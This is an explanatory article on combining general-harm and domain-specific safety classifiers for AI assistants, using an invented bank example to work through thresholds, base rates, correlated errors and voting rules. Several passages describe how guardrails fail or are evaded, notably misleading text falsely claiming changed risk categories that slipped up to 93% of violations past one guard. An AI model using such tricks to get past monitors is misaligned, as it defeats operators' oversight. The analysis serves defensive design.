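# Combining general-harm and domain-specific safety classifiers under shared decision thresholds

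## General harm classifiers, domain policy classifiers and their errors

A safety classifier is a model that reads a text and scores how likely it is to break some rule. Companies that offer AI assistants run such classifiers alongside the model that writes the answers, and block, escalate or reroute a message when the score is high enough. Some companies use both a general harm classifier, which scores text for common kinds of harm such as violence, hate or self-harm in any application, and a domain policy classifier, which scores text for breaches of the rules of one field or one operator, such as a bank or a biology laboratory. Combining them means turning two scores into one decision about each message, and choosing the thresholds to suit that decision. The mathematics is old and fairly simple, but few studies test a general classifier together with a domain one, so much of the evidence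 below comes from single classifiers or related kinds of detector.

### A bank's assistant

Suppose a bank's app has a chat assistant that answers customers' questions about cards, fees and transfers. A general harm classifier scores the conversations for threats, self-harm and hate. A domain policy classifier scores them for content the bank does not want from its assistant, namely personal investment advice and help evading the checks the bank must run on customers, such as proof of identity or reports on large deposits.

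The bank and its figures are invented, but the arrangement is common. *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a product manual from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes ready-made filters for categories such as hate and violence, alongside "denied topics" that each operator writes. A standard example in the manual is investment advice at a bank. AWS defines this topic in plain language as "inquiries, guidance, or recommendations regarding the management or allocation of funds or assets".

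General harm classifiers and domain policy classifiers detect different problems. "Should I buy SPY today?" (SPY is a fund that tracks the US stock market) is harmless in almost any setting. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a Bloomberg study, counts it as a breach because financial firms must follow rules about who may tell whom to buy, sell or hold. Almost all the general guardrails tested in the study failed to flag it.

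### Where the classifiers sit, and what follows a flag

A classifier can score the customer's message, the assistant's answer, or both. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis produced with NVIDIA, describes the tradeoff. Checking the message can stop a bad request before the main model uses any compute on it. Checking the answer can catch a bad reply to a harmless question, but the system may have to withhold the reply until the check finishes.

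For *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), three financial experts labelled 1,020 pairs of query and response against Chinese financial regulations. Only the response broke the rules in 2.9% of the pairs, and only the query did in 44.9%. Language models wrote both the queries and the responses, and the set deliberately includes many violations, so these shares are no guide to real traffic. But if the bank checks only users' messages, it will miss the first kind of pair altogether and block the second kind, even though the assistant would have given an acceptable answer.

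The operator decides what the system does after a flag. The simplest choice is to refuse with a fixed message that the operator writes. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* describes settings that the operator can choose separately for prompts and for responses. One setting only reports the detection, so a bank could try out a classifier on live traffic before it refuses anyone. Gehrmann and colleagues describe human review, in which a person can escalate the case, cut off a malicious user or label the text to improve the classifier. The system can also fall back to a less capable model for the flagged request, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5.

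These choices affect how serious a mistake is. A wrong refusal annoys a customer, a wrong referral takes a few minutes of an employee's time, and a wrong fallback may only make the answer a little worse.

### Score and threshold

A classifier gives each text a numerical score, and a higher score means the text is more likely to be a violation. The system acts when the score is at or above a set value, called the threshold.

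When a language model is the classifier, the score usually comes from the model's own word probabilities. In *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) cut the model's output off just before the verdict, read the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word, and scaled the two to add up to one. The default threshold is then 0.5. Scores are calibrated if they match the actual rate of violations, so that 70% of the texts with a score of 0.7 are violations. This procedure doesn't guarantee calibration, which becomes important when merging two scores.

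Some products don't show their scores. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes filters that assign each text one of four confidence levels (none, low, medium, high) and let the operator choose one of three filter strengths. Low strength blocks only high-confidence detections, medium also blocks medium-confidence ones, and high also blocks low-confidence ones. In effect, the strengths are three thresholds on one hidden score, with a higher strength meaning a lower threshold.

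### One classifier at three thresholds

Suppose the bank's compliance staff label ten messages by hand, and the domain policy classifier scores them.

| Score | Message | Under the bank's rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | Which of these two funds should my pension go into? | violation |
| 0.86 | How do I keep a deposit under the amount you report? | violation |
| 0.71 | What happens when you report a large deposit? | permitted |
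| 0.64 | If you were me, would you sell now? | violation |
| 0.42 | What is the difference between a fund and a share? | permitted |
| 0.33 | Can my cousin show his passport instead of mine? I'd rather you didn't have my name. | violation |
| 0.21 | Why do you need a copy of my passport? | permitted |
| 0.08 | How do I change my PIN? | permitted |
| 0.05 | Is the branch open on Saturday? | permitted |
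| 0.02 | I have lost my card. | permitted |

With the threshold at 0.8, the system flags the two highest-scoring messages. Both are violations, so it refuses no permitted questions, but it misses the other two violations. At 0.6 it flags four messages: three violations and a customer's permitted question about how reporting works. At 0.3 it catches all four violations but also blocks two permitted questions.

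Two rates describe each of these outcomes. The false positive rate is the share of permitted texts that the system flags, which is 0%, then 17% (one of six), then 33%. The miss rate is the share of violations that the system fails to flag, which is 50%, then 25%, then 0%. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, uses the same two rates, which it calls FPR and FNR. Many papers instead report the share of violations caught, called recall or the true positive rate, so a recall of 90% is a miss rate of 10%.

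A threshold's operating point is the pair of false positive rate and miss rate it produces. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 100%, 75% and 67% at the three thresholds. Unlike the two error rates, precision depends on how common violations are in the traffic, and this causes most of the trouble with rare violations.

### The ROC curve

The ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic, a term from radar) plots the share of violations caught on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis as the threshold changes. When the threshold is above every score, the system flags nothing and the point is in the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, the point moves up by a quarter each time the threshold passes a violation and right by a sixth each time it passes a permitted message. For the ten messages, the curve goes up twice, right, up, right, up,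 and then along the top edge to the right-hand corner, where the system flags everything. The curve for a perfect classifier would go straight up the left side, while the curve for a useless one would stay close to the diagonal.

The curve has steps because the data are finite. Any threshold above 0.71 and up to 0.86 gives the same operating point. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) found that ignoring these steps had distorted published results. It rebuilt 21 classifiers that judge the safety of AI agents by text similarity. Their public code estimated error rates by drawing straight lines between neighbouring thresholds. For one classifier, this gave a false positive rate of 50% at a threshold of 0.5, while counting the flags gave 23 out of 1,500, or 1.5%.

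Real curves have many more steps and look smooth. One of the classifiers that Chegini and colleagues tested was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model that they prompted to act as a general harm classifier. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts with human labels, and without step-by-step reasoning, it gave these operating points:

| False positive rate | Violations caught | Miss rate |
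|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| 3% | 77.3% | 22.7% |
| 5% | 84.0% | 16.0% |
| 15% | 96.4% | 3.6% |

Raising the false positive rate from 1% to 3% increases detection by almost 26 points, while raising it from 5% to 15% adds about 12. Each additional point of false positives therefore increases detection roughly ten times as much at the strict end of this curve as at the loose end. When two classifiers share one false positive allowance, the slopes of their curves determine which should get the next point.

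Neither the area under the curve nor accuracy at the default threshold is a safe basis for choosing a classifier that will run at a strict threshold, though people often reduce the curve to one of them. In another experiment, Chegini and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to detect unsafe text and compared its verdicts with and without prior reasoning. Reasoning made the model more accurate overall, but at a 1% false positive rate it caught only 13.8% of violations with reasoning, compared with 40.0% without. Reasoning had pushed the scores towards 0 and 1 even when the verdict was wrong, so a strict threshold could no longer separate confident errors from correctly detected violations.

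An operating point also depends on the texts as much as on the classifier. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) ran Llama Guard 3, Meta's general harm classifier, with its built-in yes-or-no verdict. On one curated set, it missed 15% of violations and blocked 9% of permitted cases. On attacks that try to hijack an AI agent through planted instructions, it missed 46% at nearly the same false positive rate, 10%. The false positive rate also varies with the permitted texts. Gehrmann and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 flagged 0.2% of 649 ordinary business queries. For the permitted inputs from their red-teaming sessions, where testers were trying to provoke failures, their reported precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 3%. A bank that takes its false positive rate from somebody else's test set may therefore be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

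A classifier's operating point can shift even when the texts it scores stay the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies guardrails whose thresholds stay fixed while developers update the underlying model. It counts a guardrail as damaged if its false positives at least double or at least halve. The paper treats halving as a sign that the guardrail has started to fail open, meaning that it lets more harmful text through.

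### Rare violations

Most of the bank's customers don't ask for anything the policy forbids. Suppose the assistant receives one million messages in a month, and 1,000 of them are violations. Suppose also that the domain policy classifier catches 90% of violations at a 1% false positive rate, a far better operating point than Qwen's on ToxicChat. It flags 900 violations and 9,990 of the 999,000 permitted messages. Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, so the precision is about 8%.

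If the bank has a reviewer spend three minutes on every flag, the reviews take about 545 hours, including 500 on customers who did nothing wrong.

Accuracy does not reveal any of this. The classifier is correct on 98.99% of the million messages, but a system that flags nothing would score 99.9%. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) rejects accuracy as a sufficient measure for this reason. It adds that neither precision nor recall is sufficient alone, because a classifier with high precision can still miss most of the risk and one with high recall can still raise many false alarms.

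In general, if a share π of messages are violations, the classifier catches a share r of them, and f is its false positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

When π is small, the second term in the denominator dominates, and catching more violations barely raises precision. If the bank's classifier caught every violation, precision would rise only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47% if detection stayed the same. But detection would fall, because the bank would have to move to the far left of the ROC curve, where the curve is steep and each small cut in the false positive rate causes many more misses.

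The same formula explains why precision on a benchmark is such a poor forecast. Dou and colleagues' test set has violations in 73% of its queries. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, compared 19 guardrails on a set balanced between safe and unsafe texts. About 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are toxic. Gehrmann and colleagues, thinking about a deployed financial product, use an example with one malicious query in 10,000. Put the bank's classifier, with its 90% and its 1%, into each of these settings:

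| Setting | Share of violations | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues' queries | 73% | 99.6% |
| Kang and colleagues' balanced set | 50% | 98.9% |
| ToxicChat | 7% | 87% |
| The bank | 0.1% | 8.3% |
| Gehrmann and colleagues' example | 0.01% | 0.9% |

In the last row, the system blocks about a hundred permitted queries for each violation it catches, and Gehrmann and colleagues conclude that such a guardrail is unusable. The bank may well fall between the last two rows, but it will not know exactly where, because the violations its classifier misses can go unnoticed.

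### Two thresholds and one decision

The discussion so far has covered one classifier with one threshold. Artificial Analysis advises operators to favour whichever error is less serious for their product, which means being strict for clinical or regulated systems and permissive for consumer chat. The bank's assistant is both a regulated system and a consumer chat product. The bank would accept many false alarms on messages that may be about suicide, but it might not on questions about funds, because thousands of customers ask permitted questions about them every day. If the two classifiers worked independently, the bank would pick a point on each one's ROC curve.

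But the customer sends one message and gets either an answer or a refusal, and a mistaken refusal affects them the same way whichever classifier caused it. The second classifier adds its own false flags to the 9,990, some on the same messages and some on new ones, and it may also catch violations that the first one missed. Neither ROC curve shows the error rates of the two classifiers together, so if the final decision is what matters, the bank can't choose its two thresholds from those curves alone.

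## Can one classifier do both jobs?

If one classifier could enforce both kinds of rule, the bank might need only one threshold. Three claims support using two classifiers. First, general harm classifiers miss breaches that are harmful only under a field's rules. Second, the same words may be permitted in one field and forbidden in another. Third, training a classifier on one field's rules may make it worse at other things, so the bank can't safely turn its general harm classifier into a domain one. The main objection is that a modern language model can read the bank's policy together with each message, which may make a separate domain policy classifier unnecessary.

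### What general classifiers miss

Kang and colleagues compared their 19 guard models on rules from eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. A language model split more than 150 policy documents into rules that each forbid one specific thing, and grouped the rules into risk categories. Models with few safety restrictions then wrote messages that break each rule. For most domains, the researchers also prompted a model for the smallest edit that would make a message's purpose acceptable while keeping its sensitive subject. The permitted messages therefore contain alarming words too, so a guard can't do well just by reacting to those words.

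The main results are F1 scores. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is high only when both are high. At a threshold of 0.6, the bank's classifier had 75% for both on the ten labelled messages, so its F1 was 75 on a scale of 100. Like precision, F1 depends on how common violations are. A classifier that catches 90% of violations at a 1% false positive rate has an F1 of 94 on a balanced set and 15 on the bank's monthly traffic. Balanced sets are also lenient about false positives. A system that flagged every message would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 67.

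Here are six of the guards on four parts of the benchmark:

| Guard | Messaging | Finance | EU AI Act | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 71.1 | 90.4 | 67.9 | 85.0 |
| LLM Guard (running on GPT-4o) | 76.8 | 85.9 | 50.8 | 83.9 |
| MDJudge 2 (OpenSafetyLab) | 73.7 | 76.9 | 64.0 | 89.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 62.1 | 58.5 | 5.3 | 83.5 |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 39.1 | 64.1 | 28.3 | 80.2 |
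| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 20.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

No guard scored highest in every part of the benchmark. LLM Guard led on social media, the Granite Guardian models on finance, law, education and human resources, and MDJudge 2 on cybersecurity. Kang and colleagues call this domain specialisation and suggest that it comes from each guard's training data. But Granite Guardian 3B was within eight points of the best score in every part, so these differences alone are a weak reason to add a second classifier. Some of the very low scores may also come from strict default thresholds.

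A general guard reached 90 on the finance benchmark, which seems to support using a single classifier, but only for deliberate wrongdoing such as insider trading, money laundering and falsified accounts, because that is what the finance rules cover. Kang and colleagues told the model that extracted the rules to skip routine compliance, such as disclosures about whether a product suits a client. The benchmark would therefore cover the bank's customer who asks how to keep a deposit under the reporting limit, but not the one who asks which fund her pension should go into, because her question is harmless except under the rules on financial advice.

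The questions about the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, come closer to requiring specialist knowledge. They involve requests for help with AI systems the law prohibits, such as some that sort people by biometric data. Granite Guardian 3B had the best F1 score, 67.9, barely above the 67 a system would get by flagging everything. On single queries without the conversations, which an appendix reports separately, it flagged 87% of violations and 93% of permitted queries. All 19 guards flagged permitted queries at least as often as violations, so none could usefully tell the two apart at their default settings. The F1 scores obscure much of this problem, since Llama Guard 2 scored 47.8 and Llama Guard 4 only 5.3, but Llama Guard 2 flagged 91% of the permitted single queries, compared with 28% for Llama Guard 4.

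The benchmark's design may partly explain the poor results. The prompt for writing violations specified subtle requests with plausible business reasons, so the permitted queries may have looked more alarming than the forbidden ones. Results were much better on GDPR, the EU's data protection law. On single queries, NVIDIA's Aegis Defensive caught 84% of GDPR violations and flagged 13% of permitted queries. This might be because general guards often have a privacy category.

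Kang and colleagues didn't test any domain policy classifiers, so they can't show that one would have done better. For the bank, the more direct evidence is still that general guardrails failed on the SPY question in Gehrmann and colleagues' study.

### The same words under different rules

Even a better general-harm classifier can be wrong when policies differ. "If you were me, would you sell now?" breaks the bank's rules, but a licensed investment adviser might allow its own assistant to answer. A classifier that sees only the message gives it the same score at both firms, so if they share a threshold, the result is wrong for one of them. Separate thresholds could correct the result for this message, but every other message that scores between those thresholds would also be treated differently at the two firms.

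*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a couple embracing, which is harmless by ordinary standards but violates the strictest of the paper's five policies.

Developers therefore have to give the classifier the bank's policy. They can train it on examples labelled under the bank's rules, which produces a standard domain policy classifier, or they can include the rules as text with every message. The conflict between policies is a good argument against a general classifier with fixed rules, but it doesn't show that the bank needs two models.

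### A classifier that reads the policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons about whether a user's message breaks a written policy. The policy goes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model reads before the user's message. Artificial Analysis tested versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, using a policy it wrote in the structure OpenAI recommends, with definitions, lists of what violates the policy and what is safe, and a few worked examples. The bank could define personal investment advice in the same format, with "What is the difference between a fund and a share?" as an example of a safe question.

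But Artificial Analysis used one broad policy about violence, crime, self-harm and similar dangers on three general test sets, so its results don't show whether gpt-oss-safeguard would follow a bank's rules. Artificial Analysis says future benchmarks should measure the ability to follow a policy supplied at run time.

*SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in a family of guard models from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The models take a list of rules in ordinary language and the content to check, which can include images and the assistant's reply. They return a verdict of safe or unsafe and the title of the broken rule. In slow mode, they summarise the content and mark each rule as hit, not hit or not applicable before giving a final verdict. In fast mode, they skip these steps.

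The model also has a hybrid mode, in which it first gives a quick verdict. Its confidence is the probability of that verdict, scaled in the same way as Chegini and colleagues' scores. If the confidence reaches a set level, the model stops, and otherwise it works through the rules. Hybrid mode is therefore a cascade inside one model, in which only doubtful messages get the check that needs more compute.

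A model that has learned to treat a subject as unsafe may keep doing so even when a policy permits that subject. To counter this, Bai and colleagues trained SingGuard on the same content under different rules. They widened a rule, narrowed it or added an exemption, then relabeled the content under the new rule.

The strongest argument for the single model is that this flexibility doesn't seem to make it worse at ordinary moderation. Averaged over nine sets of text queries, the 8-billion-parameter SingGuard had an F1 of 87.4, compared with 77.0 for Llama Guard 3 and, among newer guards, 84.9 for Qwen3Guard (in its strict mode) and 86.7 for YuFeng-XGuard. The developers took these measurements themselves, but the results suggest that one model could both read a bank's policies and detect general harm well.

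Bai and colleagues built a test of how well models handle changed rules, with 2,000 examples in four equal groups. Each example has an active policy that includes some irrelevant rules as distractions. The table shows the share of correct verdicts for SingGuard in slow mode and for two general-purpose models without special guard training.

| Usual verdict | Correct verdict under the active policy | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-32B-Thinking | SingGuard |
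|---|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | unsafe | 52.4% | 64.8% | 75.8% |
| safe | safe | 94.4% | 93.2% | 91.6% |
| unsafe | safe | 73.8% | 73.6% | 72.2% |
| safe | unsafe | 38.0% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Average | | 64.7% | 70.9% | 74.2% |

Investment advice at a bank is usually safe content that a new rule forbids. SingGuard caught 57% of such violations. It also flagged 8.4% of the content that was safe both by default and under the active policy. At that rate, the bank's assistant would wrongly flag about 84,000 messages a month. The rate would probably be lower on real traffic, which is easier than a test full of distractions, but it would have to be much lower to match the 1% in the earlier example.

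SingGuard scored only about three points higher on average than Qwen3-32B-Thinking, a larger model that Bai and colleagues used off the shelf. Much of the ability to follow a new rule may therefore come from general reasoning, and may improve as general models do.

The test has no domain policy classifier trained on the same rules, so it can't show whether a specialist would have missed fewer violations. Language models wrote the new rules, and a real compliance department's policy may be longer and less clear. Bai and colleagues warn that ambiguous or conflicting rules can lead to inconsistent verdicts. They also report accuracy at only one setting and give no ROC curve, so the bank can't tell how many violations SingGuard would catch at a 1% false positive rate. This is a particular concern in slow mode because reasoning made Chegini and colleagues' Llama classifier perform worse at that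 rate.

### Training on a single policy

Piao and colleagues tested how a guard trained on one policy performs under others. They built a benchmark, SafeEditBench, by editing unsafe images so that only the forbidden detail changed, such as replacing a weapon with a camera. This gave 62 pairs of nearly identical images. Human annotators labelled the images under five policies, from L1, which permits everything, to L5, which forbids even ordinary affection. Piao and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general vision-language model, on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. The scores are F1 for L2 to L5 and accuracy for L1, which has no violations.

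| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| On L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| On L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |

Piao and colleagues conclude that existing guards can't generalise from one policy to another. The row of zeros is the most dramatic support for this, but it arose because every training image is safe under L1, so the model learned to answer "safe" every time. Training on L4 or L5 did some damage, but much less, and less consistently, than the zeros suggest. Training on L4, which is close to mainstream norms, lowered the L5 result by 12 points but improved the results on L1 and L3. Training on L5 lowered accuracy on L1 by about seven points, or roughly eight images, and made little difference on L2.

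QwenGuard-7B offers better evidence that specialised training weakens performance on other tasks. Its developers trained it on a fixed set of nine harm categories, and it scored 84.6 on the benchmark for those categories, compared with 57.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. But it averaged only 32.8 on SafeEditBench, compared with 48.7 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 36 on four tests of general visual understanding, compared with 57. The training method seems to matter a great deal. When Piao and colleagues used the same data with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts instead of teaching the model to copy answers, the average on the general visual tests stayed at 57.

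Broader training can have uneven results too. Kang and colleagues compared four generations of Llama Guard on Instagram's rules. Average F1 rose from 29 in the first generation to 61 in the fourth, but the score for hate speech fell from 78 in the third to 73 in the fourth.

This is a reason for the bank to train a separate domain policy classifier and leave the general one unchanged. If training on investment advice makes the domain classifier worse at detecting threats, the general harm classifier can still detect them.

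The same paper also gives a reason to doubt the policy-reading model. Piao and colleagues trained their own guard, SafeGuard-VL, to judge images against whatever policy it is given. Its best version averaged 49.4 on SafeEditBench, less than one point above the untrained model. On a different test, SingGuard scored almost ten points above an untrained model of similar size. The image test is small and some of its policies are deliberately strange, so it is weak evidence about how a model would apply a bank's text rules. Still, neither test shows a model that can reliably enforce an unfamiliar policy just from reading it.

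### Cost, policy changes and audits

None of these papers compares the speed of a pair of classifiers with that of one policy-reading model. SingGuard took 0.43 seconds per example in fast mode, 0.67 in hybrid mode and 7.28 in slow mode. For the bank's million messages, processed one after another, that would take about 120, 190 and 2,000 hours. Hybrid mode scored 73.8% on the test of changed rules, close to slow mode's 74.2%, so there is little reason to run the full reasoning on every message. Two fixed classifiers can run at the same time, so the customer waits only for the slower one, but the bank pays for both. Which design is cheaper depends mainly on the size of the models and the length of the policy.

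A policy-reading model is faster to change. If a regulator issues a new rule, the compliance staff can add it to the policy text the same day, whereas a trained classifier needs new labelled examples and another round of training. But adding a rule to the prompt doesn't ensure that the system enforces it, as the 43% of missed violations shows. The bank would therefore need to test the new policy on labelled messages and check that its old threshold still works.

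Making the policy easy to edit also makes mistakes easier. SingGuard judges content only against the active policy and may label any risk the policy doesn't cover as safe. If an employee rewrites the section on investments and accidentally deletes the one on self-harm, the system may stop catching messages about suicide. A separate general-harm classifier would still catch them.

Attackers can also try to change the rules. Kang and colleagues added misleading text to messages that five guards had all caught. One trick was to claim falsely that the risk categories had changed. Together, the tricks got 20% of the messages past WildGuard and 93% past Granite Guardian 5B, with the other three guards in between. A model that expects new rules in its input may be especially vulnerable to fake rule changes.

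SingGuard's slow mode gives an auditor a record of each rule and the evidence for or against a breach, whereas a bare score from a domain policy classifier doesn't identify the rule. However, Bai and colleagues found that the reasoning could merely justify the model's first verdict, and they adjusted the training to reduce this. The record is a useful guide for a reviewer, but it doesn't prove why the model flagged the message. In hybrid mode, confident verdicts come with no record.

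Separate classifiers make a different part of the audit easier. The bank can see whether a flag came from the general rules or its own, and the compliance staff can replace the domain classifier without retesting threat detection. With one shared model, any policy edit could affect any verdict, so the bank would have to repeat all its tests.

The bank could also combine the designs, using a fixed general harm classifier for dangers that rarely change and a policy-reading model as its domain policy classifier. Even if it used one model for everything, it would probably want a separate verdict for each set of rules, because it accepts more false alarms about suicide than about funds. It could run the model twice on each message, once with the general policy and once with its own, but it would still need a rule for combining the two verdicts into one decision.

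## Combining yes-or-no verdicts

The simplest way to combine two classifiers is to give each its own threshold and use only their verdicts, flag or no flag. Under the any-flag rule, the system acts if at least one classifier flags the text. Under the all-flag rule, it acts only if every classifier does. Under a voting rule, it acts if a set number of them do, such as two out of three. With only two classifiers, any voting rule is equivalent to one of the first two rules.

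### How false positives add up

Let a be the false positive rate of the bank's general harm classifier and b that of its domain policy classifier. The bank has to measure both on the same messages, and both sets of rules must permit those messages. Adding a and b counts a message twice if both classifiers flag it, so the any-flag rule has a false positive rate of

a + b − c,

where c is the share of permitted messages that both flag. Since c can't exceed the smaller of a and b, the combined rate is at least the larger of the two rates and at most their sum. If both rates are 1%, the overlap settles the rest:

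| Where the two classifiers err | Overlap | Any-flag false positive rate | Wrong flags among 999,000 permitted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same messages | 1% | 1% | 9,990 |
| Independently | 0.01% | 1.99% | 19,880 |
| Never on the same message | 0% | 2% | 19,980 |

Errors are independent if a false flag from one classifier does not change the chance of a false flag from the other. The overlap is then the product of the two false-flag rates, a × b, which is tiny when both rates are low. Independent classifiers therefore give the bank almost as many false flags as classifiers that never raise them on the same input.

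With k independent classifiers, each with rate a, a permitted message gets through only if none of them flags it, which has probability (1 − a)^k. The any-flag false positive rate is therefore

1 − (1 − a)^k,

or 4.9% for five classifiers at 1% each and 9.6% for ten. One classifier that checks every message in a conversation compounds in the same way. If a customer sends ten harmless messages and the errors are independent, there is a 9.6% chance of at least one wrong refusal. Real errors probably cluster, so fewer customers would meet one, but a customer with an honest question about reporting rules might meet several in a row.

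### Misses that both classifiers share

Under the any-flag rule, a violation gets through only if both classifiers miss it. If each misses 20% of violations independently, the pair misses 20% × 20%, or 4%. This is the usual argument for a second layer, and it depends heavily on the two classifiers' misses being independent.

Suppose a quarter of the violations are disguised, such as by fiction or slang. Each classifier catches all the plain violations and misses 80% of the disguised ones, so each misses 20% overall. Even if their errors on the disguised messages are independent, both miss 64% of that quarter, which is 16% of all violations. Adding the second classifier therefore cuts the misses from 20% to 16%, rather than to the 4% expected if errors were independent across all violations. This can happen even when the two models share no code or training data, as long as the same messages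 are hard for both.

For two classifiers with the same miss rate m, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones. In the example it is 0.75. The same formula gives the overlap in false positives, where correlation is welcome because it lowers the any-flag rate. A near copy of the first classifier is therefore cheap and almost useless. An ideal partner would raise the same false alarms and miss different violations.

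The all-flag rule lowers the false positive rate to the overlap c, but it misses every violation that either classifier misses. The table assumes independent classifiers that look for the same violations, each with a 1% false positive rate and a 20% miss rate.

| Rule | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 1% | 20% |
| Any of two | 1.99% | 4% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 36% |
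| At least two of three | 0.03% | 10.4% |

The vote among three beats the single classifier on both errors, but real classifiers would have to come close to independence to match it.

A study of robots offers counts against which to check that assumption. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, built two monitors that warn when a robot is about to fail at a task. A detector judges the current camera image, and a predictor estimates the risk of the robot's next planned movement. Each has its own threshold, which the researchers set separately on successful runs, and either can raise the alarm. In 150 test runs with a control model called OpenVLA, half of which failed, the alarms fell like this:

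| Alarm from | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitors | 41 | 6 |
| Predictor only | 17 | 7 |
| Detector only | 4 | 8 |
| Neither | 13 | 54 |

The any-flag rule caught 62 of the 75 failures and raised 21 false alarms. The all-flag rule caught 41 and raised 6. The predictor alone would have caught 58 with 13 false alarms, so adding the detector under the any-flag rule caught four more failures and raised eight more false alarms.

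Both monitors missed 13 of the same failures and shared six false alarms. With these individual miss rates, independent monitors would both have missed about 7 failures, and they would have shared two or three false alarms. With a second control model, both monitors missed 9 of 60 failures, compared with about 4 expected if their errors were independent. This overlap is unsurprising because the predictor reuses the part of the detector that turns an image into a risk score. Two safety classifiers built on the same language model might share errors for a similar reason.

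Liu and colleagues prefer the any-flag rule, which beat the all-flag rule on their main measure in all four simulated settings. But that measure scores early alarms higher and weights failed and successful runs equally, and failures were common in all four settings. For OpenVLA, switching from the all-flag to the any-flag rule caught another 28% of failures and raised the false positive rate by 20 percentage points. If the rates changed by the same amounts on the bank's traffic, the bank would catch 280 more violations a month and wrongly flag about 200,000 more messages.

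### Same target or different targets

The robot monitors both look for failure, so an alarm from one can confirm an alarm from the other. The bank could do the same with two domain policy classifiers. Suppose each catches 90% of the 1,000 monthly violations at a 1% false positive rate. If their errors are independent, the all-flag rule flags 810 violations and about 100 permitted messages, which raises precision from 8% with one classifier to 89%. But if the second classifier repeats half of the first one's false flags, 4,995 of them remain and precision is only 14%.

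A general harm classifier and a domain policy classifier have different targets, so the all-flag rule misses almost all violations of both kinds. Suppose the month's messages include 100 threats or messages about self-harm, in addition to the 1,000 breaches of bank policy. The general classifier catches 90% of those 100 messages and flags 1% of everything else, including the policy breaches. The domain classifier flags 1% of the 100. The all-flag rule then catches only 9 of the 1,000 policy breaches and about one of the 100 threats and self-harm messages. The general classifier's failure to flag "If you were me, would you sell now?" is no evidence that the question is permitted, because nobody trained it to recognise investment advice.

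The any-flag rule catches 901 of the breaches and 90 of the threats. The domain classifier alone would have caught 900 breaches, so adding the general classifier catches only one more. The bank's false positive rate rises to nearly the sum of the two classifiers' rates, and the main benefit is detecting threats as well as breaches.

In practice, the two classifiers' targets can overlap. Helping a customer evade identity checks breaches the bank's policy and may also be a crime that a general classifier covers. When both classifiers cover a message, one can catch it if the other misses it, so the bank should measure the overlap separately for each kind of violation.

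### The best weights for a vote

A plain vote counts every classifier equally, even if one is much more reliable than the others. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the best weights for a group of sensors that each report only yes or no. Let π again be the share of messages that are violations, and let classifier i catch a share rᵢ of them at a false positive rate of fᵢ. The system starts from log(π / (1 − π)). It adds log(rᵢ / fᵢ) for each classifier that flags the message and log((1 − rᵢ) / (1 − fᵢ)), which is negative for any useful classifier, for each one that doesn't. It acts if

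log(π / (1 − π)) + Σ (flagged) log(rᵢ / fᵢ) + Σ (not flagged) log((1 − rᵢ) / (1 − fᵢ)) > 0.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the message is a violation, so this rule makes the fewest errors overall. If one kind of error is worse than the other, the threshold changes from zero to the logarithm of the ratio of the harm from a false alarm to the harm from a miss.

The weights follow from the error rates. With natural logarithms, a flag from a classifier that catches 90% at a 0.1% false positive rate adds 6.8, while a flag from one that catches 50% at a 5% false positive rate adds 2.3, so it takes three flags from classifiers like the second to outweigh one from the first.

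For the bank's two domain policy classifiers, at 90% and 1% each, the totals are:

| Flags | Total | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.1 | 8 to 1 that it is a violation |
| One | −4.7 | 110 to 1 that it is permitted |
| Neither | −11.5 | 98,000 to 1 that it is permitted |

If the bank considers both errors equally bad, it should act only when both classifiers flag the message. If it would accept more than 110 false alarms to prevent one miss, it should act on a single flag. For two equally good classifiers with one target, the choice between the all-flag and any-flag rules therefore depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm and on how rare violations are.

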